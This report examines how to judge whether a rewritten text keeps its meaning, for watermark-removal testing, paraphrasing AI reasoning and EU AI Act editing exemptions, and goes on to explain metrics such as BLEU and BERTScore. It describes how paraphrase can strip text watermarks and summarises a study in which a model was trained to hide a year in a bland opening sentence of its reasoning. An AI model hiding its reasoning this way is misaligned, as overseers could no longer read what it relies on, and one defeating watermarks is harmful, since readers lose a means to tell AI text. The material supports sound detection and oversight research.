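# Measuring whether rewritten text keeps its meaning: watermark removal, paraphrased AI reasoning and editing exemptions

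## Three settings that depend on keeping the meaning

A meaning-preserving transformation, such as paraphrase, translation or copy-editing, is a change to a text's wording, order, format or language that is intended to keep its meaning. People in three fields now need a way to judge whether two differently worded texts mean the same thing. Watermark researchers rewrite AI-written text to see whether a hidden mark in it survives. AI safety researchers rewrite the reasoning a model writes before it answers, in case the wording carries information a human reader cannot see. European regulators have to decide which AI edits change a text too little to require marking it as AI-made.

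### Text watermarks

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, and then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Many of these draws make no difference to the reader. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence describing the weather as "cold and…", where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey" with hardly any change in meaning. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in such choices that a detector with the right key can find.

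*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed the design that most later work starts from. Before each new token, the software runs the previous token through a hash function (a fixed scrambling rule) and uses the result to seed a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fixed share γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. The software then adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token before converting the scores to probabilities. Because the split depends on the preceding token, the same word can be green in one place and red in another, and readers don't notice the watermark.

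With δ = 2, a setting that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used, the push multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. If "overcast" and "grey" each had a 50 percent chance and only "grey" were green, "grey" would come up 88 percent of the time. The push has almost no effect where the model has no real choice. Suppose "Obama" has a 99.9 percent chance of following "Barack" but is on the red list. Even if every other token were green, its chance would drop only to about 99.3 percent.

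The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. It rebuilds the green list at each position from the token before it and counts how many tokens are green. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should land on green at the rate γ. The z-score measures how far the actual count G, in a text of T tokens, lies above the expected count γT, in units of the standard deviation:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

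In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the text has 36 tokens and γ is 0.25, so an unwatermarked text should contain about 9 green tokens. The watermarked text contains 28. The standard deviation is about 2.6, so the surplus of 19 is more than seven standard deviations. They report a z-score of 7.4 and a probability of roughly 6 in 100 trillion that this would happen by chance. They suggest flagging a text when z exceeds 4, which should wrongly flag about three in 100,000 unwatermarked texts. The formula is still in use, and *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) calls it the standard green-list score.

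Short passages carry too little evidence to detect a watermark. If half the tokens are green when chance would give a quarter, the z-score is about 3.5 for 36 tokens, which is below the threshold, and about 6.9 for 144 tokens. Passages full of fixed expressions, names and formulas also carry too little evidence, because the model had few choices of token.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024, and it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. To draw each word from those probabilities, it uses a key and the few preceding words instead of a random number. The model still chooses "overcast" in one sentence and "grey" in another, but someone with the key can check whether a run of choices matches the ones the key would have produced.

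A watermark removal attack is a rewrite intended to stop the detector from finding the watermark. Replacing single words takes many changes. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 tokens, all of them green, where half the vocabulary is green at each position and the attacker knows the green lists. Changing 200 tokens can spoil up to 400 positions, because each token also determines the green list for the next one. That still leaves 600 green tokens, compared with the 500 expected by chance, and a z-score of 6.3. Rewording whole passages is more promising. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text may no longer carry a detectable mark after heavy editing, paraphrase or translation. An attacker can use a paraphraser, a person or model that puts the text into other words, but gains little if the result doesn't keep the original meaning.

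### Chains of thought and hidden messages

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. Asked for the price of seven tickets at 12 euros each with 10% off, a model may first write that seven times 12 is 84 and that 10% of 84 is 8.40, then answer 75.60. Writing the steps down often improves results on complex problems, since the model can draw on its earlier steps as it continues. Developers can also monitor the steps for plans or motives that the answer alone would not reveal, provided the text reflects the reasoning the model actually used.

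A model's written reasoning might not show a reader all of its steps. The model could in principle use steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside text that looks ordinary, to leave information for its own later use. Where several phrasings would serve the reader equally well, it could pick the one that stands for some intermediate result and then decode that result a few lines later. Hiding reasoning steps in the wording, where a reader does not see them, is called encoded reasoning.

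In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) built a small working example of hidden reasoning. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer political questions from invented users as each user would like. Each user gave a birth year and their age when a president they liked or disliked was elected, but did not state their politics. For example, a user born in 1950 who liked the president elected when they were 22 means Richard Nixon, elected in 1972, and so probably leans conservative. The model could not reliably work this out in one step, so Roger and Greenblatt trained it to begin with one of 18 bland sentences, one for each US presidential election from 1952 to 2020. The sentence "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand" stood for 1972.

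A reader would take that sentence as filler, but the model used it to record the year. With such notes, its answers agreed with the user's views 80 percent of the time, against 54 percent when it answered directly. Randomly chosen openings brought no gain, so the benefit came from the code rather than the extra words. The code was not easy to learn, and in two of six training runs the model failed to use it accurately. The researchers had introduced the code deliberately. They thought 2023 models were unlikely to be hiding their reasoning this way on mathematics and logic problems, but expected the behaviour to become more likely in stronger models.

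Their remedy is a paraphrase defence, which rewrites a model's text to remove signals carried by its wording while keeping its content. Suppose a second model turns the opening into "I'll think this through before I answer" and the first model continues from there. The rewrite drops the reference to 1972 but keeps everything the sentence openly said. Roger and Greenblatt want the paraphraser to be the weaker model, so that it cannot read the code and carry it over. In most of their tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote text from the stronger GPT-4.

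Watermarking and hiding messages in text use similar methods. Two of the codes that Roger and Greenblatt tested were adapted watermarks, and in one the secret message determined which tokens were green. An ordinary watermark has to convey only that a model wrote the text, with almost no false alarms, while encoded reasoning has to convey enough to help with the problem at hand.

### The EU's marking duty

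Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers, broadly the companies and public bodies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to give AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, audio and video a detectable mark that software can read. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, with a grace period until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

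The purpose is to let people tell AI content from other content and check where it came from. The law doesn't specify a technique. A watermark suits text because it stays with the words when someone copies and pastes them. Anthropic cites the Act as its reason for adding one. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a marking method must withstand both common alterations and adversarial attacks, including attempts to remove the mark, as far as technically feasible.

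Roughly, the duty does not apply where the system merely assists with standard editing, the Act's term for preparing existing content for publication, or where it does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. This report calls any such rule an editing exemption. If a user pastes in "The comittee have rejected the plan on Tuesday" and gets back "The committee rejected the plan on Tuesday", the system has corrected spelling and grammar, which the European Commission's guidelines list as exempt. If the same user asks for a summary of the committee's minutes, the summary needs a mark. The guidelines, which do not bind the courts, leave the wide range of rewording between these cases to case-by-case assessment.

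The marking duty in the same guidelines does not cover the intermediate reasoning of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. A developer who paraphrases an agent's chain of thought for safety reasons therefore does not have to mark the paraphrase.

### The common form

In all three settings, somebody has to establish whether the rewrite y means the same as the original text x. Each setting also has a second aim.

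| Setting | Original x | Rewrite y | Second aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark removal | A watermarked text | An attacker's paraphrase | Lose the watermark |
| Paraphrase defence | A model's written reasoning | A trusted paraphraser's version | Lose any hidden signal |
| Editing exemption | A text the user supplies | The AI system's edited version | Decide whether y needs a mark |

The attacker must remove the watermark and the safety researcher must remove the code, and both must keep the meaning. Either demand is easy to meet alone, since copying the text unchanged keeps the meaning and deleting it all removes the watermark or code. Meeting both is possible because language usually offers many ways to say the same thing. Corradetti (2026), in *Linguistic Holonomy and Statistical Watermarks*, cites Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* (1947), which tells one trivial anecdote about a man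 on a bus 99 times, in different registers, tenses and verse forms. On Corradetti's account, a watermark uses the freedom in wording that remains once the meaning is fixed. The 18 opening sentences used the same freedom, and a spelling correction stays within it.

An attacker must both keep the meaning and defeat a detector, and can succeed at either while failing at the other. Under the editing exemption, by contrast, whether an edit keeps the meaning largely decides whether it needs a mark. The provider also has a stake in the answer, since a finding of "same meaning" removes the obligation to mark the edit.

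Corradetti suggests that a permissible rewrite should be approximately reversible, meaning that one could recover something close to the original x from the rewrite y. Translation passes this test, but inventing a story from a one-line premise fails because too much of the story was never in the premise. The test is harder to apply to a chain of rewrites, such as a text translated from English into German, then French, then back into English. Comparing each version with the one before it may give a different verdict from comparing only the first with the last, because shifts too small to notice at any single step can add up.

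Providers rely on tests of removal attacks when choosing a watermark, and the regulators, journalists and fact-checkers who use the detector rely on those tests indirectly. If testers accept garbled rewrites as faithful, they will report that a sound watermark is broken. If they reject faithful rewrites, they will approve a watermark that a competent paraphraser can remove.

Developers who monitor a model's reasoning need the paraphrase to keep every step that the answer depends on. Roger and Greenblatt found that paraphrasing reduced performance by 8 percent on a varied set of instructions, but very little on mathematics problems. A developer may mistake a drop caused by lost meaning for the removal of a hidden code, and wrongly conclude that the model's reasoning contained one.

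For the editing exemption, providers, the national authorities that supervise them, and readers all rely on the judgement. Reading "same meaning" too generously lets text that an AI system has substantially rewritten reach readers without a mark and exposes the provider to a fine, while reading it too strictly puts an AI mark on a letter that a person wrote and software only corrected for punctuation.

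## Five senses of "the same meaning"

Whether a judgement of "same meaning" is too generous or too strict depends on what has to stay the same. It may be the conditions under which a text is true, the facts in it, its usefulness for a task, its quality as an answer to a prompt, or its style and intent along with its content. A rewrite can pass on one of these and fail on another, even when the text is as short as this notice on a door:

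*The clinic will not reopen before 4 May.*

The word "paraphrase" doesn't specify which of the five senses applies. Logicians require exact equivalence, while linguists accept rough equivalence (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013, *What Is a Paraphrase?*). Bhagat and Hovy use the looser sense, which they call quasi-paraphrase. They count "their buses seat 40 students each" and "their buses cram in 40 students each" as paraphrases, although "cram in" is a criticism. They also accept "might accommodate" for "seat", although "might" turns a claim into a possibility.

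### Same truth conditions

Two sentences have the same truth conditions if they are true in exactly the same possible situations. This is also called mutual entailment, since each sentence then follows from the other. The clinic sentence is false if the clinic reopens on 3 May or earlier, and true if it reopens on 4 May, on 20 June or never. "The clinic stays shut until at least 4 May" is true and false in the same cases.

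There is one small gap. "Reopen" implies that the clinic was open at some earlier time, whereas a newly built clinic could also "stay shut". Anyone reading the notice knows that the clinic used to be open, and the usual definition allows for such knowledge. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, write φ₁ and φ₂ for the logical forms of two texts and B for the knowledge that all users of the language share. The texts are paraphrases if

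(φ₁ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₂ and (φ₂ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₁

where ∧ means "and" and ⊨ means "entails". In their example, "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails "The Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci", given that whatever people paint is their work. The reverse does not follow, because a person's work may also be a symphony.

It is often unclear what belongs in B. The first Monday in May 2026 is the 4th, so "The clinic will not reopen before the first Monday in May" is equivalent to the original if B includes that year's calendar, but not otherwise. The philosopher W. V. Quine (1951) argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that "Evening Star" and "Morning Star" cannot have the same meaning, because astronomers had to discover by observation that both name Venus. Bhagat and Hovy are more lenient and accept swaps that rest on knowledge of the world, such as "Bush declared victory in Iraq" for "The government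 declared victory in Iraq". Such swaps made up 32 percent of the changes they sampled from one collection of paraphrases and 6 percent of those from another.

Whether two words mean the same thing also depends on context. In Britain, "surgery" can replace "clinic" because it can mean a doctor's practice, but an American reader would think of an operation. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) gives a similar example, in which "financial institute" can replace "bank" when someone is withdrawing money but not when someone is standing by a river.

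People often label two sentences as paraphrases without requiring each to entail the other. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) describes a collection of paraphrases in which annotators found entailment in both directions in only 64 percent of the pairs, in one direction in 28 percent, and in neither direction in 8 percent. In one pair without entailment, one sentence was about getting something and the other about having a higher chance of getting it.

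### Same stated facts and details

A stricter comparison splits each text into separate claims, including names, numbers, dates and qualifications. Two texts contain the same facts if every claim in either has a counterpart in the other. For a single short sentence, this test usually gives the same result as comparing truth conditions.

Truths of arithmetic all have the same truth conditions, because they hold in every possible situation. "Seven times 12 is 84" and "10% of 84 is 8.40" therefore share their truth conditions, although they are different steps in working out the price of the tickets. Quine (1960) noticed more generally, in *Word and Object*, that on a broad notion of synonymy all statements that are true by meaning alone would express the same proposition. A paraphraser could ruin the calculation by swapping one arithmetical step for another, without changing the truth conditions.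 Safety researchers who paraphrase a chain of thought therefore have to check the individual claims.

Qualifications are easy to lose because the text reads much the same without them. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) separates a passage's overall message from its commitments, meaning how strong, frequent and precise its claims are. If an editor changes "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent", the overall message stays the same, but a true value of 1.49 percent would fit the original and make the edited version false. Kaliutau's test is to look for a situation that the source permits and the rewrite rules out, which doesn't require knowing which situation is real.

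Some quasi-paraphrases fail this test. Bhagat and Hovy list 25 kinds of change that can produce one, including changing a modal verb and replacing a number with an approximate equivalent, as in "at least 23" and "about 25" soldiers killed. Their two annotators accepted 80 percent of the sample sentences with a changed modal verb and 95 percent of those with an approximate number. Each percentage comes from only ten sentences, but people evidently accept such changes when the difference has no consequences.

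### Usefulness for a task, and quality as an answer

Two texts are equally useful for a task if people do the task equally well with either. The definition needs a particular task and a measure of success. The clinic sentence and its paraphrase are equally useful to a patient choosing a day to visit, because both rule out the same days. But a technician fitting text onto a 40-character display can use only the original, because it has 40 characters, counting spaces and the full stop, and the paraphrase has 43.

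A text can stay useful even when its wording changes a lot. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) altered programming tasks step by step and measured the cosine distance between the explanation a model wrote at each step and its first one. Explanations more than about 0.30 apart sound noticeably different to a reader, but more than half of the explanations that far from the first still came with code that passed the original tests. This shows that a large change in the explanation need not come with a change in what the program does. It doesn't prove that the explanations were interchangeable, because the study did not give a model a reworded explanation to work from.

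To measure quality as an answer, a judge rates the original and the rewrite separately against the prompt and checks whether the scores are about equal, without having to compare the two texts with each other. For the prompt "Write a notice about a clinic's reopening", "The clinic will reopen on 12 June" is as good an answer as the original, since the prompt didn't specify a date. This measure may be enough for someone removing a watermark from an invented story, but a rewritten news report also has to keep the facts.

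An answer can also get worse while remaining true. The philosopher H. P. Grice argues in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that speakers normally try to be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires. In one of his examples, a man planning a trip through France asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France". If the friend lives in Nice, the reply follows from that fact, but it is less useful for planning a route than "Nice".

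### Same style and intent

The most demanding sense requires the rewrite to keep the tone and the writer's purpose as well as the content. Grice's distinction between what a speaker says and what a speaker implies is useful here. When asked how a friend is doing in a new job at a bank, someone replies that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker says that the friend hasn't been to prison, but implies that he might be dishonest. Grice called such an implication an implicature.

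The clinic notice also has an implicature. Most readers will expect the clinic to reopen on 4 May or soon after, since the writer would otherwise have had little reason to pick that date. The writer never said so, and could add "and it may never reopen" without contradiction. "The clinic stays shut until at least 4 May" creates the same expectation. Grice explains that an implicature of this kind depends on what the speaker said and on the context, so saying the same thing in other words normally preserves it.

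He makes an exception for implicatures that arise from the manner of expression. A reviewer may write that Miss X sang "Home sweet home", or that she produced a series of sounds corresponding closely with its score. The content is nearly the same, but readers will take the longer version to mean that she sang badly, and an editor who shortens it to "sang" removes that criticism.

Small connecting words can matter in a similar way. Someone who remarks "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave" indicates that the man's bravery follows from his nationality. On Grice's account, the speaker has not strictly said this, and the remark would not be false if the bravery did not follow. Replacing "therefore" with "and" so leaves what the speaker said unchanged, but in a written chain of reasoning it would hide which step depends on which.

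### Six rewrites

The table applies the five senses to six rewrites. In the task, an English-speaking patient chooses a day to visit, and the prompt is "Write a notice in English for patients about a clinic's reopening". For the summary, the original is a longer notice: "The clinic will not reopen before 4 May because engineers are still repairing the heating. Until then, the pharmacy next door will issue repeat prescriptions."

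| Rewrite | Truth conditions | Stated facts | Usefulness for the task | Quality as an answer | Style and intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True paraphrase: "The clinic stays shut until at least 4 May." | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same, or very nearly |
| "Not" dropped: "The clinic will reopen before 4 May." | Opposite | Different | Lost | Same | Different |
| Date changed: "The clinic will not reopen before 14 May." | Different | Different | Reduced | Same | Different |
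| Summary of the longer notice: "The clinic will not reopen before 4 May." | Different | Some missing | Same | Lower | Partly kept |
| French translation: "La clinique ne rouvrira pas avant le 4 mai." | Same | Same | Lost, unless the patient reads French | Lower | Same |
| Change of tone: "Sorry, folks, the clinic's staying shut till 4 May at the earliest!" | Same | Same | Same | Same, unless the prompt asks for a formal notice | Different |

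Similarity of wording predicts these verdicts poorly. Dropping "not" reverses the message but leaves seven of the eight words in place. The translation keeps the content even though it shares only "4" with the original. The true paraphrase replaces a negated verb with the verb's antonym, which Bhagat and Hovy call antonym substitution. Their annotators accepted this kind of change in only 65 percent of the sample sentences, compared with 95 percent for ordinary synonyms.

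The entries under quality depend heavily on the prompt. The versions with "not" dropped and with the wrong date pass only because the prompt did not specify the facts. If the user had pasted in the original notice and asked when the clinic would reopen, both would be wrong.

### Summaries work in one direction

Everything in the summary follows from the longer notice, but nobody could work out from the summary that the heating is broken or where to collect a prescription, so the entailment runs only one way. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis make the same observation about sentence compression, where an editor shortens a sentence by dropping less important information. In their example, an editor ended the sentence "Mother Catherine, 82, the mother superior, will attend the hearing on Friday, he said" after "attend". The short version follows from the long one but is not a paraphrase of it.

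Some definitions are loose enough to include summaries. *Reluctant Paraphrase* requires only that one sentence be true in every situation where the other is, and treats a larger difference between the two sets of situations as a bigger change. Without a limit on that difference, almost no sentence would be too vague to qualify. For example, "The clinic will reopen in May or it won't" is true in every situation, so it follows from any text.

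The direction of entailment also determines which errors are possible. A summary that follows from a true notice cannot contain a false statement, though it may leave out what a reader needs. The version with 14 May entails the original, because a clinic that will not reopen before 14 May will not reopen before 4 May either, but it adds ten days of closure that nobody announced. *Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation* (2022) proposes that users of a paraphrasing system specify which relation they want: forward, reverse or both ways.

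Even a rewrite that follows from the original can mislead. If the original is true, "The clinic will not reopen before 1 May" must be true too. But readers will infer that the clinic plans to open around 1 May, just as they inferred 4 May from the original, and some will go on 1 May and find it closed.

### Small changes add up

Exact sameness is transitive, meaning that if one text has the same truth conditions as a second, and the second has the same as a third, then the first and third also share them. Sameness within a tolerance is not, because small differences can add up. Suppose an editor may move a date by one day at a time, since a day makes little difference. After 30 such edits, 4 May can become 3 June.

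Changes of wording can accumulate in the same way:

1. The clinic will not reopen before 4 May.
2. The clinic will probably not reopen before 4 May.
3. The clinic will probably reopen on or after 4 May.
4. The clinic will probably reopen in early May.
5. The clinic will reopen in early May.

A lenient reader might accept each step, since adding or deleting "probably" resembles the changes of modality on Bhagat and Hovy's list, and "early May" is an approximate date. But the last version presents the reopening as certain, which the first did not, and allows for it on 2 May, which the first ruled out. To limit the total change, a tester has to compare each version with the first when applying the tolerance.

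Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, observed this kind of drift when they had language models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one original news item, a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off the vehicle and wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined instead of the driver. After 100, a small car was receiving $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it. On news articles, the same model lost factual accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. Accuracy also fell when the researchers asked models to rephrase articles in English while preserving their full meaning. They used small models of seven to nine billion parameters, so the speed of the decline is weak evidence about today's leading systems. When they removed nearly all randomness from the model's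 choices, accuracy on the French route dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady.

So drift isn't inevitable. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row. The models soon alternated between two groups of similar wordings, so each version resembled the one from two rounds earlier. GPT-4o scored 0.81 for this resemblance, where 1 means identical. The models that repeated themselves most also tended to stay closest to the original meaning. Still, the wordings in a stable cycle may differ somewhat in meaning from the original. In one example, a sentence about stopping 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition" ended up alternating between "dominating the minority" and "overpowering the minority".

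### Whether any rewrite keeps everything

There is a serious argument that no two expressions ever mean exactly the same, and part of it is easy to accept. Quine readily grants that no two expressions match in all their psychological associations or in poetic quality. They also differ as strings of words, which is the kind of difference watermarks depend on. For example, "The clinic will not reopen before 4 May" has eight words, while "The clinic stays shut until at least 4 May" has nine.

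Quine therefore sets associations and spelling aside and asks only about what he calls cognitive synonymy, the kind that should hold between "bachelor" and "unmarried man". On one explanation, two statements are synonymous if it is true by meaning alone that one holds if and only if the other does. But the usual explanation of truth by meaning relies on synonymy. "No bachelor is married" counts as true by meaning because replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man" turns it into a truth of logic. Defining synonyms as words that speakers can exchange without making a true sentence false doesn't help either. In a language without words such as "necessarily", "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" would count as synonyms if they happened to apply to the same animals. Adding "necessarily" rules them out, but explaining that word again requires the notion of truth by meaning.

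Nelson Goodman, another American philosopher, went further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* recounts his proposal that two terms mean the same only if they apply to the same things and all matching compounds built from them do too. "Unicorn" and "centaur" both apply to nothing, but they differ in meaning because pictures of unicorns are not pictures of centaurs. This test separates every pair of terms. Even "bachelor" and "unmarried man" differ, because the phrase "a bachelor but not an unmarried man" is a bachelor-description and not an unmarried-man-description. Goodman accepted this result and concluded that likeness of meaning is a matter of degree. But identity, as Quine put it in 1960, "knows no gradations", so degrees of likeness cannot establish a single fixed meaning that every good paraphrase shares.

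Quine resolves the paradox by not requiring a paraphrase to be synonymous with the original. A speaker uses a sentence for a particular purpose, and a paraphrase is acceptable if it serves that purpose well enough. Every rewrite loses something, but the loss matters only if somebody needed what was lost. Bhagat and Hovy similarly conclude from their data that the usefulness of a kind of paraphrase probably depends on the application. Once the purpose is settled, whether a paraphrase serves it can be a question of fact, such as whether patients who read the new notice stay away until 4 May.

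The reply leaves open who chooses the use. Quine's model case is a speaker who rewords their own sentence, and he makes that speaker the judge. Someone removing a watermark fits this case only partly, because they can decide what they need from the text but did not write it. In the paraphrase defence, the developer decides which parts of the model's reasoning matter. The user of an editing tool can judge whether a letter still serves its purpose, but its recipients may care about something else in it.

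People also can't foresee every use of a text. Grice compares information to money, which people often give without knowing how the recipient will want to spend it. The one-line summary is enough for a patient choosing a day, but not for one who needs a prescription. When a text has many unknown readers, it is therefore safer to check whether the stated facts have survived than whether the text still works for one chosen task, even though checking the facts will reject some rewrites that would have harmed nobody.

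## How the common measures compute a score

Checking facts by hand is slow, and studies of paraphrase involve many rewrites. For example, Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, ran several kinds of attack on 1,024 watermarked texts for each of six watermarks. Researchers therefore rely mostly on automatic scores. These scores differ in which sense of "the same meaning" they come closest to measuring.

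| Measure | What it compares | Closest sense of sameness |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU and other word overlap | Words and phrases that both texts contain | None of the five, only similar wording |
| BERTScore | Each word with its nearest counterpart in the other text | Same stated facts, loosely |
| Sentence embeddings | One vector for each text | Same stated facts, more loosely still |
| Mutual entailment | Whether each text follows from the other | Same truth conditions |
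| Question answering | The answers a reader can get from each text | Same stated facts |
| Model judge | Whatever the instructions list | Depends on the instructions |
| Human rating | Whatever the question to the raters covers | Depends on the question |

To measure how useful rewritten text is for a task, safety researchers also use task accuracy, which is the share of problems a model still solves when it works from that text.

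### Word overlap

*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced the best-known formula as a quick way to grade machine translations against human ones. To apply it to a rewrite y of an original x, a program lists every run of n consecutive words in y (its n-grams) and computes the share pₙ that also occur in x, for each n from 1 to 4.

Each word in x can count as a match only once. Without that rule, the useless translation "the the the the the the the" would score 7 out of 7 against "The cat is on the mat". With the rule it scores 2 out of 7. The four shares then go into a geometric mean:

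BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty, which stops a very short text from scoring well just because its few words all match. It equals 1 if y is longer than x, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the number of words in x and c is the number in y.

For the notice "The clinic will not reopen before 4 May", the results are as follows.

| Rewrite | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
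|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date changed: "The clinic will not reopen before 14 May" | 7/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| "Not" dropped: "The clinic will reopen before 4 May" | 7/7 | 5/6 | 3/5 | 1/4 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| True paraphrase: "The clinic stays shut until at least 4 May" | 4/9 | 2/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 1 | 0 |

The version with the wrong date scores highest. All seven words of the version without "not" occur in the original, but only four of the nine words in the true paraphrase do ("the", "clinic", "4" and "May"). The paraphrase scores zero overall because it shares no run of three words with the original, and a geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero.

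Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score machine translation over many sentences, not to check a single paraphrase. They warned that scores for individual sentences often differ from human judgement, and they pooled the counts over about 500 sentences, where a share of zero is very unlikely. In most of their tests, they compared each translation with two or four human ones, which gives a good translator's choice of words more chances to match. The three programs and two translators they tested still ranked in the same order when each translation was compared with only one human translation. Someone checking a paraphrase usually has one original and one rewrite. Smoothed versions of BLEU avoid the zero for single sentences, but they still count only shared words and phrases.

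BLEU measures precision, the share of y that appears in x, rather than recall, the share of x that appears in y. The difference matters for summaries. The longer clinic notice, which also mentions the heating and the pharmacy, has 25 words, and its one-sentence summary has 8. Every word and phrase in the summary occurs in the notice, so precision is 1, but recall is 8/25, or 0.32. BLEU accounts for the missing material only through the brevity penalty, which lowers the score to 0.12.

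The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). When computed on single words, it is called ROUGE-1 F1, which people use mainly to grade summaries. Diaa and colleagues subtract it from 1 to measure how much an attack has changed the wording, which is a sensible use because word overlap reflects only wording. By their measure, dropping "not" changes the wording by 0.07, and the true paraphrase changes it by 0.53.

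Self-BLEU also measures wording. It scores each text in a set against the others and averages the results, so a low value means that the texts are varied. Some studies use the same name for the BLEU score between a paraphrase and its source. A low value is desirable there too, because it shows that the paraphraser did more than copy. But an unrelated text, such as a soup recipe, would also get a low score against the clinic notice, so self-BLEU needs to be used with a separate measure of meaning.

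### BERTScore

Different words can have the same meaning. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the sentence "people like foreign cars". Measured against that sentence, "people like visiting places abroad", which shares two words with it, gets a higher BLEU score than "consumers prefer imported cars", which shares one.

Their measure replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "May" in "4 May" gets a different one from "may" in "the clinic may reopen". The program then compares vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

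cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Each token in the original takes its best match in the rewrite, and the average of these best matches is the recall. Precision starts from the tokens of the rewrite instead:

R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/|y|) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

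Here |x| and |y| are the numbers of tokens. BERTScore usually means the F1 score of these two.

An example with invented similarities shows how the averaging works. Suppose "not" is deleted from the clinic notice, the seven remaining words each match their counterparts at 0.95, and the closest match for "not" is 0.50. Precision is 0.95, recall is (7 × 0.95 + 0.50)/8 = 0.89, and F1 is 0.92. To reach the same F1, the true paraphrase would need its word matches, including those for "stays", "shut" and "least", to average about 0.92. In a text of 200 words, the same missing "not" would lower recall by only about 0.002.

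An optional version gives more weight to rare words. A word's weight is −log(m), where m is the share of the reference sentences that contain it. If "not" occurs in one sentence in ten and "clinic" in one in a thousand, their weights are 2.3 and 6.9. This helps when rare words, such as names, carry most of the information, but it means that losing a "not" lowers the score even less.

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore by comparing its scores with human ratings of translation systems. For German into English, the correlation was 0.999 for BERTScore and 0.971 for BLEU. For Turkish into English, where there were only five systems to compare, it was 0.499 for BERTScore and 0.657 for BLEU. These figures are based on averages over whole systems, in which errors on single sentences largely cancel out, so they are weaker evidence that BERTScore can show whether a particular rewrite kept its meaning.

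### One vector for a whole text

Embedding similarity reduces each text to a single vector. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) produces a vector for each token in a sentence and averages them. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their averages. Some studies instead report the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, so a distance of 0.30 is a similarity of 0.70.

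What the cosine measures depends on how the model was trained. Reimers and Gurevych compared cosine scores with human ratings of how closely pairs of sentences are related. On a standard test, averaging the vectors from the original BERT gave a rank correlation of 0.46, where 1 would mean that the scores and the ratings put the pairs in the same order. Averaging older word vectors that ignore context did better, at 0.58. The correlation for BERT rose to 0.77 after they trained it on about a million sentence pairs labelled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral".

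A stricter definition of similarity was harder to learn. Reimers and Gurevych also used 6,000 pairs of social media arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, in which two arguments count as similar only if they make similar claims and give similar reasons. The correlation was 0.74 when the training data covered all three topics, but 0.51 when the model was trained on two and tested on the third. Comparing chains of thought requires something like this stricter definition, because the rewrite has to keep the reasons as well as the conclusion.

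Paraphrase researchers often use another measure of this kind, P-SP, from Wieting, Gimpel and colleagues (2021), in *Paraphrastic Representations at Scale*. Its English version learned from 25.85 million pairs of paraphrases. For each sentence s with paraphrase t, the training program looks through a batch of other sentences for the one closest to s, called t′, and adjusts the vectors to reduce

max(0, 0.4 − cos(s, t) + cos(s, t′))

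The true paraphrase must therefore score at least 0.4 higher than the unrelated sentence closest to s. The batch is unlikely to contain a copy of s without its "not", so the model gets little training in distinguishing such a copy from a paraphrase.

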